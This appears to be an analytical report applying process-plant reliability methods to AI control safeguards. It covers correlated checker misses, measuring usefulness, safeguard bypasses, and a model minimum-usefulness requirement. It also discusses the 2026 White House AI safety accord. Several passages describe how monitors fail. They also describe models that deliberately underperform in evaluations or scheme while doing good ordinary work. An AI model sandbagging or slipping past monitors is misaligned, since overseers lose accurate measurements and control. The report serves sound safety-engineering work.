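Engineers don't assume that redundant transmitters are fully independent, so their formulas include a common-cause term. AI checkers may have much more in common, because their developers train them on similar data with similar methods.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that also works for two checkers with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$:

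$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly the two checkers tend to miss the same dangerous actions. If one checker misses 10% of these actions and the other misses 5%, the share that both miss depends heavily on $\rho$.

| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the better checker's misses that the other also misses |
|---|---|---|
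| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 44% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 57% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 100% |

The two middle values come from an experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, in which 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true. The researchers used simple classifiers called probes to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. When they paired models from different families instead of the same family, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, although the correlation also fell.

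Making the checkers more accurate may therefore help more than making them more varied. In the example, switching to a different family would cut joint misses from 2.9% to 2.2%. Halving both miss rates at the original correlation would cut joint misses to about 1.3%.

Errors may be more highly correlated on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Neither this study nor the one by Gorbett and colleagues tested checkers on dangerous actions, so a developer can't use their values directly. But their results make it hard to justify assuming the 5% common-cause share used earlier for transmitters.

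Shared errors affect safety and usefulness in opposite directions. Suppose either of two checkers can block an action, and each blocks 1% of harmless actions. Together they block about 2% if they are independent, but only 1% if they always object to the same actions. A developer who wrongly assumes independence will overestimate false blocks and underestimate misses. If both checkers must agree to block an action, as in auto mode, the developer will instead underestimate false blocks and overestimate misses.

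The direct check is to run all the checkers on the same dangerous actions and count how many they all miss, rather than multiplying their separate miss rates. This requires knowing which actions are dangerous. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute that gives two models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, and an evaluator can detect it without knowing which statement is true. The method misses shared errors in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

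### Trips are counted whole, but usefulness comes in degrees

An AI agent's work may be late, half finished or correct but hard to use, so somebody has to decide how much it is worth.

Owners of process plants have a milder version of this problem with partial trips, because they can value a partial trip by the production lost. An AI developer can also assign values to partial results, but this takes more judgement. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, an agent finishes 900 in full, does 60 in a read-only mode and loses 40. If a read-only result is worth half as much as a finished one, the agent keeps 93% of the value. If it is worth a tenth as much, the agent keeps only 90.6%. The system would therefore meet a 92% minimum under the first valuation but not under the second.

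The developer should therefore set the scoring rules before the test. Zhao suggests grading failures by severity and stating which grades count. In Zhao's example of a customer-support model, wrong billing advice is a serious failure, while an awkward phrase is not.

The graders can also be wrong. Zhao notes that people disagree, and that AI judges tend to favour longer answers and answers from their own model. If the fallback model writes longer answers than the untrusted model, an AI judge may therefore overrate it and understate how much usefulness is lost when tasks are diverted. To check for this, the developer can have people grade a random sample without knowing which model did the work, then compare their grades with the AI judge's.

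### How long the numbers stay valid

Plants often use the same type of transmitter for many years, so past failure data remain relevant. AI developers replace their models every few months, and users keep finding new uses for them. Ziosi and colleagues warn that these changes can make safeguards outdated, so that they let harmful behaviour through or block legitimate work.

A model's accuracy can change when its work changes, even if the model stays the same. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If four-fifths of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, the model would get about 84% right. With the proportions reversed, it would get about 62% right.

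Process engineers also have to reassess a safety function when the plant changes, so AI differs mainly in how often this is necessary. A reliability figure for an AI system is of little use without a date and a version number. Zhao recommends that every reliability claim identify the system version, the expected use and the measurement method, because a change in any of them can invalidate the result.

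It also helps to test the safeguard on both a fixed sample of harmless actions and a fresh one. If an updated safeguard blocks more of the fixed sample, it has become stricter. If the block rate rises only in the fresh sample, the agent's work has probably changed.

### Why usefulness is easier to estimate than safety

These problems affect both sides of the comparison, but they affect the safety side much more. A developer can estimate the false-block rate by drawing harmless actions at random from the agent's real work. These actions are plentiful, and a well-behaved model doesn't choose them to mislead the test, so the rate is an ordinary statistical estimate that becomes more precise with a larger sample.

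To show with 95% confidence that the safeguard blocks fewer than 1% of harmless actions, a developer needs about 300 independent harmless actions without a false block, which a busy agent can produce in a day. By the same calculation, showing that the safeguard misses fewer than 1% of dangerous actions takes about 300 dangerous actions without a miss, and showing that it misses fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000. Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions for its test of auto mode. Even a test with 3,000 dangerous actions would measure the miss rate only for actions like those in the sample, and a misaligned model might do something else.

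Zhao's customer-support example shows how to use such estimates in a decision. The buyer accepts the system only if the upper 95% confidence bound on serious failures is below 2.5%. The estimated failure rate is 1.8%, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence isn't sufficient. If the estimate stayed at 1.8%, a sample two to three times as large would bring the bound below the limit. The same rule would work for false blocks, and for accidental misses if the developer could collect enough of them. However, a larger sample can't determine what a model would do deliberately.

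The usefulness estimate assumes that the model is working as intended, because Redwood Research defines usefulness for a model that is not scheming. A good result is therefore not evidence that the model is safe, since a misaligned model could do excellent work on every ordinary task and easily meet the minimum.

A model that isn't working as intended could also distort the measurement. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that models may deliberately underperform in evaluations. Suppose a model could complete 80% of a set of tasks but completes only 60% when the developer tests it without safeguards. If it then completes 57% with safeguards, the developer will conclude that 95% of its usefulness remains, when the true figure is about 71%.

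A badly configured test could produce the same error even with an honest model. The developer should therefore compare the result without safeguards to other evidence of what the model can do, such as its success on similar tasks in real use, and explain any large gap before relying on the ratio.

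## Writing the minimum usefulness requirement

Nobody can check a rule that an agent must "keep 85% of its usefulness" until somebody specifies which tasks count, what happens to blocked work and how to measure the result. The person who writes the rule usually works for the organisation that runs the agent. That organisation is in the same position as a plant's owner.

Take an invented company that wants an untrusted model to maintain its internal software. All the figures for this company are made up.

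### Name the tasks and the fallback

The requirement starts with the agent's tasks because both usefulness and danger depend on them. Ziosi and colleagues explain that risk-management standards also start with a system's intended use, operating conditions and boundaries. They warn that intended uses are not enough for the most capable AI systems, so the owner should also list the tasks that staff might give the agent without permission. For example, somebody fixing a bug may ask the agent to correct the bad records that the bug left in a live database.

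The company's agent may fix bugs, write tests and update software libraries. It may not change live databases or access permissions.

When a safeguard stops a task, a weaker trusted model takes over and delivers 40% as much value as the untrusted model would have. The requirement has to specify this fallback because the agent's usefulness depends on it.

### Fix the safety requirement

The owner should set the safety requirement before anyone sees the usefulness results. An owner who already knows that a loose setting keeps 97% of the agent's usefulness will be tempted to choose a safety limit that allows that setting. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual order, in which an organisation decides at the planning stage how much risk is acceptable, then analyses the risk and reduces it until it meets that standard.

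The company expects the agent to attempt about 50 harmful actions a year by mistake, each of which would take staff about a day to repair. It can tolerate three of these, or 6%. It allows the safeguards to miss 5% while they are on, and leaves 1% for actions that occur while somebody is bypassing them. The bypass formula gives a total just under the limit:

$$0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.0595$$

The 5% limit applies to each type of dangerous action separately. It would be far too lax for actions that could cause a catastrophe. It also covers only mistakes, so the agent, however useful, must pass a separate assessment of deliberate misbehaviour.

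### Find the point at which people stop using the safeguard

The company has allowed 1% for bypasses, so it needs to know how useful the agent must be to keep them below that level. It runs a randomised trial on low-risk work, using versions of the safeguard that block different amounts of harmless work.

| Usefulness kept | Work done during a bypass |
|---|---|
| 97% | 0.4% |
| 88% | 0.7% |
| 85% | 0.9% |
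| 80% | 4% |
| 70% | 10% |

Bypassing rises sharply below 85%, so the company sets 85% as the minimum. An owner who can't run a trial before launch will have to guess the minimum, and should label it as a guess and replace it at the first review.

Staff may also move to a less guarded system, and the agent's own logs won't record the switch. One sign is that staff give the agent fewer tasks but finish as much work as before. If the guarded agent keeps only 75% of the untrusted model's usefulness and another tool with few checks offers 80%, staff have little reason to stay with the agent. The minimum may therefore have to rise when a better alternative appears.

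If the owner makes the agent harder to bypass, for example by blocking other tools, staff may accept a less useful agent, so the minimum can be lower.

### Add the cost of false blocks

The company may want more than 85% for financial reasons. Without safeguards, the agent would do work worth $600,000 a year. At 85% usefulness, the company loses $90,000 of this, and at 92% it loses $48,000. As in the economic method for process plants, the company compares the $42,000 difference with the extra cost of safeguards good enough to reach 92%. If that cost is $25,000 a year, the company has a good reason to aim for 92%.

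The document should record both numbers and the reasons for them. Lowering the 85% requirement would reduce safety because it would lead to more bypasses. The owner can give up the 92% requirement without reducing safety, since it only saves money. If the document contained only the higher number, a manager who later wanted to relax it wouldn't know how far it could safely fall.

### Set the minimum for the whole workflow

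The minimum should apply to the complete job, from the request to the accepted result. Suppose the company has two independent checks that each divert just under 11% of harmless tasks to the trusted model. Either check alone would keep about 94% of the agent's usefulness, but together they divert about 20% of the tasks and keep only 88%. A 92% minimum for each check would therefore allow a workflow that misses the company's target.

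A single usefulness figure for the whole workflow lets the engineers choose which check to loosen. They should loosen the one that gives up the least safety for the usefulness gained.

### State the measure, the sample and the review date

Usefulness is the value of the work that the agent and its fallback complete with safeguards on, divided by the value of the work that the agent completes alone with safeguards off. The company runs the tests without safeguards on copies of real tasks in an isolated environment. People agree on the scoring rules before they see any results.

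The sample has to be large enough to distinguish 88% from 85%. Suppose the agent completes 80% of equally valuable tasks without safeguards, and the whole workflow completes 70.4% with them, which is 88% as many. With 500 tasks in each test, the lower 95% confidence bound on usefulness is about 83%, so the company hasn't shown that it meets the 85% minimum. With 2,000 tasks in each, the bound rises to 85.4%. Running the same tasks with and without safeguards would probably reduce the number needed.

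The safety limit is harder to demonstrate. With only 52 dangerous actions, as many as Anthropic had in its real "overeager" set, a safeguard that caught every one would still have an upper bound of 5.6% on its miss rate. A safeguard that missed 4% would need about 1,300 test actions of each type to bring the bound below 5%, so most of them would have to be synthetic.

The requirement also needs a review date. Three months would be reasonable for this company, with an extra review whenever it changes the model, the safeguards, the fallback or the list of tasks. Each review should include the bypass records as well as the test results.

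### Three settings compared

The company tests three settings of its safeguards, which differ in how suspicious a task must look before the trusted model takes over. Each setting's miss rate is for the type of dangerous action it misses most often, and the samples are large enough to support the results.

| Setting | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless work diverted | Usefulness kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
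| A | 2% | 50% | 70% | Too little usefulness |
| B | 4% | 20% | 88% | Passes |
| C | 10% | 5% | 97% | Too many misses |

Only B meets both the 5% safety limit and the 85% minimum.

A has the lowest miss rate in testing, but the trial suggests that 10% of the work would take place during bypasses at A's level of usefulness. If dangerous actions are as common during bypasses as at other times, A would be the least safe setting in use, missing about 11.8% of them overall, compared with 10.4% for C and 4.7% for B.

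### What to do if no setting passes

If the company makes 92% its minimum, no setting passes. It then has several options.

- **Improve the safeguard.** A more precise version of B that still missed 4% but diverted only 13% of harmless work would keep just over 92% of the agent's usefulness.
- **Make recovery cheaper.** B would also reach 92% if the fallback delivered 60% of the untrusted model's value instead of 40%.
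- **Narrow the tasks.** Suppose a quarter of the work, by value, involves deployment scripts, on which B keeps only 70% of the agent's usefulness. It keeps 94% on the rest, so B would pass if the company took deployment scripts off the list.
- **Do without the agent.** The company can keep its current way of working until better safeguards are available.

Narrowing the tasks can improve the percentage while making the company worse off. Without the deployment scripts, the agent would deliver about 70% of the value of the original workload, down from 88%. The owner should therefore report how much work it has excluded. It must also measure the misses again, because the remaining tasks may involve different dangers.

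Since the 92% was a financial goal, the company could also accept B at 88%. It should not go below 85% or relax the safety limit. A setting between B and C might reach 92% but miss, say, 6% of dangerous actions, which is over the 5% limit. If the owner could raise the limit whenever usefulness fell short, the safety requirement would matter only when meeting it sacrificed little usefulness. An owner who comes to believe that 5% was the wrong limit can still revise it, but only for reasons that would apply even if the agent were useful enough.

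### Model wording

The company could write the requirement like this:

1. This requirement covers the agent when it fixes bugs, writes tests or updates libraries in internal software. The agent must not change live databases or access permissions.
2. When a safeguard stops a task, the approved trusted model takes it over. A member of staff takes over any task that the trusted model can't finish.
3. While they are on, the safeguards must miss no more than 5% of dangerous actions of each listed type. No more than 1% of the agent's work may take place while anyone is bypassing them. The agent must also pass a separate assessment of deliberate misbehaviour.
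4. With all safeguards on, the whole workflow must deliver at least 85% of the value that the agent alone delivers without them on the same tasks. The company's target is 92%, but missing the target doesn't breach this requirement.
5. The company must test usefulness on a random sample of the past month's tasks, using scoring rules fixed in advance. The upper 95% confidence bound on misses and the lower 95% confidence bound on usefulness must meet the limits in clauses 3 and 4.
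6. The company must repeat the tests every three months, and before it changes the model, the safeguards, the fallback or the list of tasks.
7. If no setting meets both clause 3 and clause 4, the company must improve the safeguards or the fallback, remove tasks from the list or stop using the agent. It must not relax clause 3 in order to meet clause 4.

Another organisation would need different numbers, but it should keep the last clause. Without it, a team under pressure could treat the safety limit and the usefulness minimum as equally negotiable.

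### The case for a minimum

If false blocks cause bypasses, a minimum usefulness requirement can make people safer by preventing those bypasses, as the comparison of A and B illustrates.

A written minimum can also discourage safeguards that do well in tests but are too impractical to use. Redwood Research's Buck Shlegeris writes that staff at AI companies often complain about impractical suggestions from safety researchers. He found it healthy to think about the problem as a developer in a hurry would, because this led to better trade-offs. A written minimum would make every safety team consider how much its proposals reduce the AI's usefulness.

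Not acting can be risky too. If a safeguard wrongly stops an agent from fixing a security hole, the hole stays open until somebody else fixes it. The owner can estimate this kind of harm from its own records, unlike the danger from a less careful rival.

Making AI more useful may also lead its developer to spend more on safety. Shlegeris argues that if extra progress brings diminishing returns, a more capable developer will spend more on safety. But he expects the effect to be weaker in practice because advances spread to other AI companies. The effect also depends on the developer taking the risks seriously, and a commercial developer may keep the gain for itself.

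### The case against a minimum

The main objection is that a minimum could be used to justify weakening safety. A safety limit that always takes priority should prevent this, but it is hard to measure how many dangerous actions the safeguards miss. A team that can't meet both limits honestly may find it easier to test the safeguards on dangerous actions that are easier to catch than to make the agent more useful. It would then appear to meet both requirements with weaker safeguards than before.

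Shlegeris also doubts regulation by risk threshold, although in principle a cap on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would lead companies to choose the most efficient safety measures. He expects companies to impose risks of around 10% or 20% a year, and thinks governments that believed this would do something much more drastic than argue over which of the two to allow. If a regulator does require companies to show that their risk is below a threshold, he expects the problem to be an inaccurate risk assessment rather than a threshold that is too high.

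If he is right, adding a usefulness minimum to such a rule could make things worse. An inaccurate assessment would let a company pass the safety test with weak safeguards. The usefulness minimum would then be the only effective limit, and it would push the company to weaken its safeguards further.

Owners also have a reason to seek usefulness even without a rule, because they bear the losses from false blocks. Other people may bear much of the harm from a harmful action that the controls miss. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that the American public bears the consequences of AI developers' unsafe decisions and calls for strong legal liability and regulation. On this view, outsiders should concentrate on the harm that developers don't bear.

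Thinking like a developer has a drawback too. Shlegeris worries that it has led him to focus on what people with little influence can achieve and neglect how to bring about major changes at AI companies. A safety team that has to show that every proposal meets a usefulness minimum could develop the same habit.

The case for a minimum usefulness requirement is strongest inside an organisation, where the owner can see how people respond to the safeguards and bears the consequences. The case is weak for a regulator, which will usually know less than the developer about how good the safety tests are.

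### A binding minimum, an indicator or a target

A minimum usefulness requirement can have different degrees of force.

| | Binding minimum | Monitored indicator | Owner's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the number | Regulator, customer or owner | Regulator or owner | Owner |
| Response to a shortfall | Fix the problem or withdraw the agent | Investigate the cause | Owner decides whether to act |
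| Main advantage | Prevents the use of unworkable safeguards | Detects changes in real use | Easy to adapt to each deployment |
| Main weakness | Creates pressure to understate misses | Acts only after losses begin | Owner can ignore it |

A binding minimum makes sense when an interruption is itself dangerous, as in aviation, or when an owner has good evidence that staff will bypass the safeguard if usefulness falls below a certain level. The company's 85% is such a minimum, while its 92% is only a target.

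For most other deployments, an indicator is probably better. The owner could track false blocks, bypasses and completed work, and investigate when any of them changes sharply. A regulator that wanted to know whether safeguards were workable could ask for these figures without setting a required level. It would learn about bypasses without giving developers a new reason to loosen their safeguards.

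As a compromise, an AI standard could copy IEC 61511's approach to spurious trips. It would require every owner to state and explain a minimum level of usefulness, but let the owner choose the number. Some owners would choose a number too low to have any effect, but an auditor could at least ask them why.

### What the White House deadlines cover

Six large AI companies will soon have to write standards for their own safeguards. On September 29, 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

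The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from the White House's statement.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
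| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The reported commitments don't mention usefulness or false blocks. The "minimum internal standards" due in January set a minimum only for the safety controls. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should monitor models' alignment "around critical areas" and keep models from getting into technical systems in unexpected ways. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that nobody has defined the critical areas and that the companies have no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards.

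The commitments are voluntary, and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce them. A company choosing between settings like A, B and C faces a conflict between innovation and safety, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the September meeting that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety".

Because the standards are internal, each company can decide whether to include a usefulness requirement. The accord leaves open whether its measures will later become law, so the first versions could influence what regulators eventually require. The companies should start with safety limits, since the accord as reported sets no numerical ones. They should also record false blocks and bypasses from the beginning. An auditor who tests a safeguard only while it is on could approve one that staff regularly turn off.
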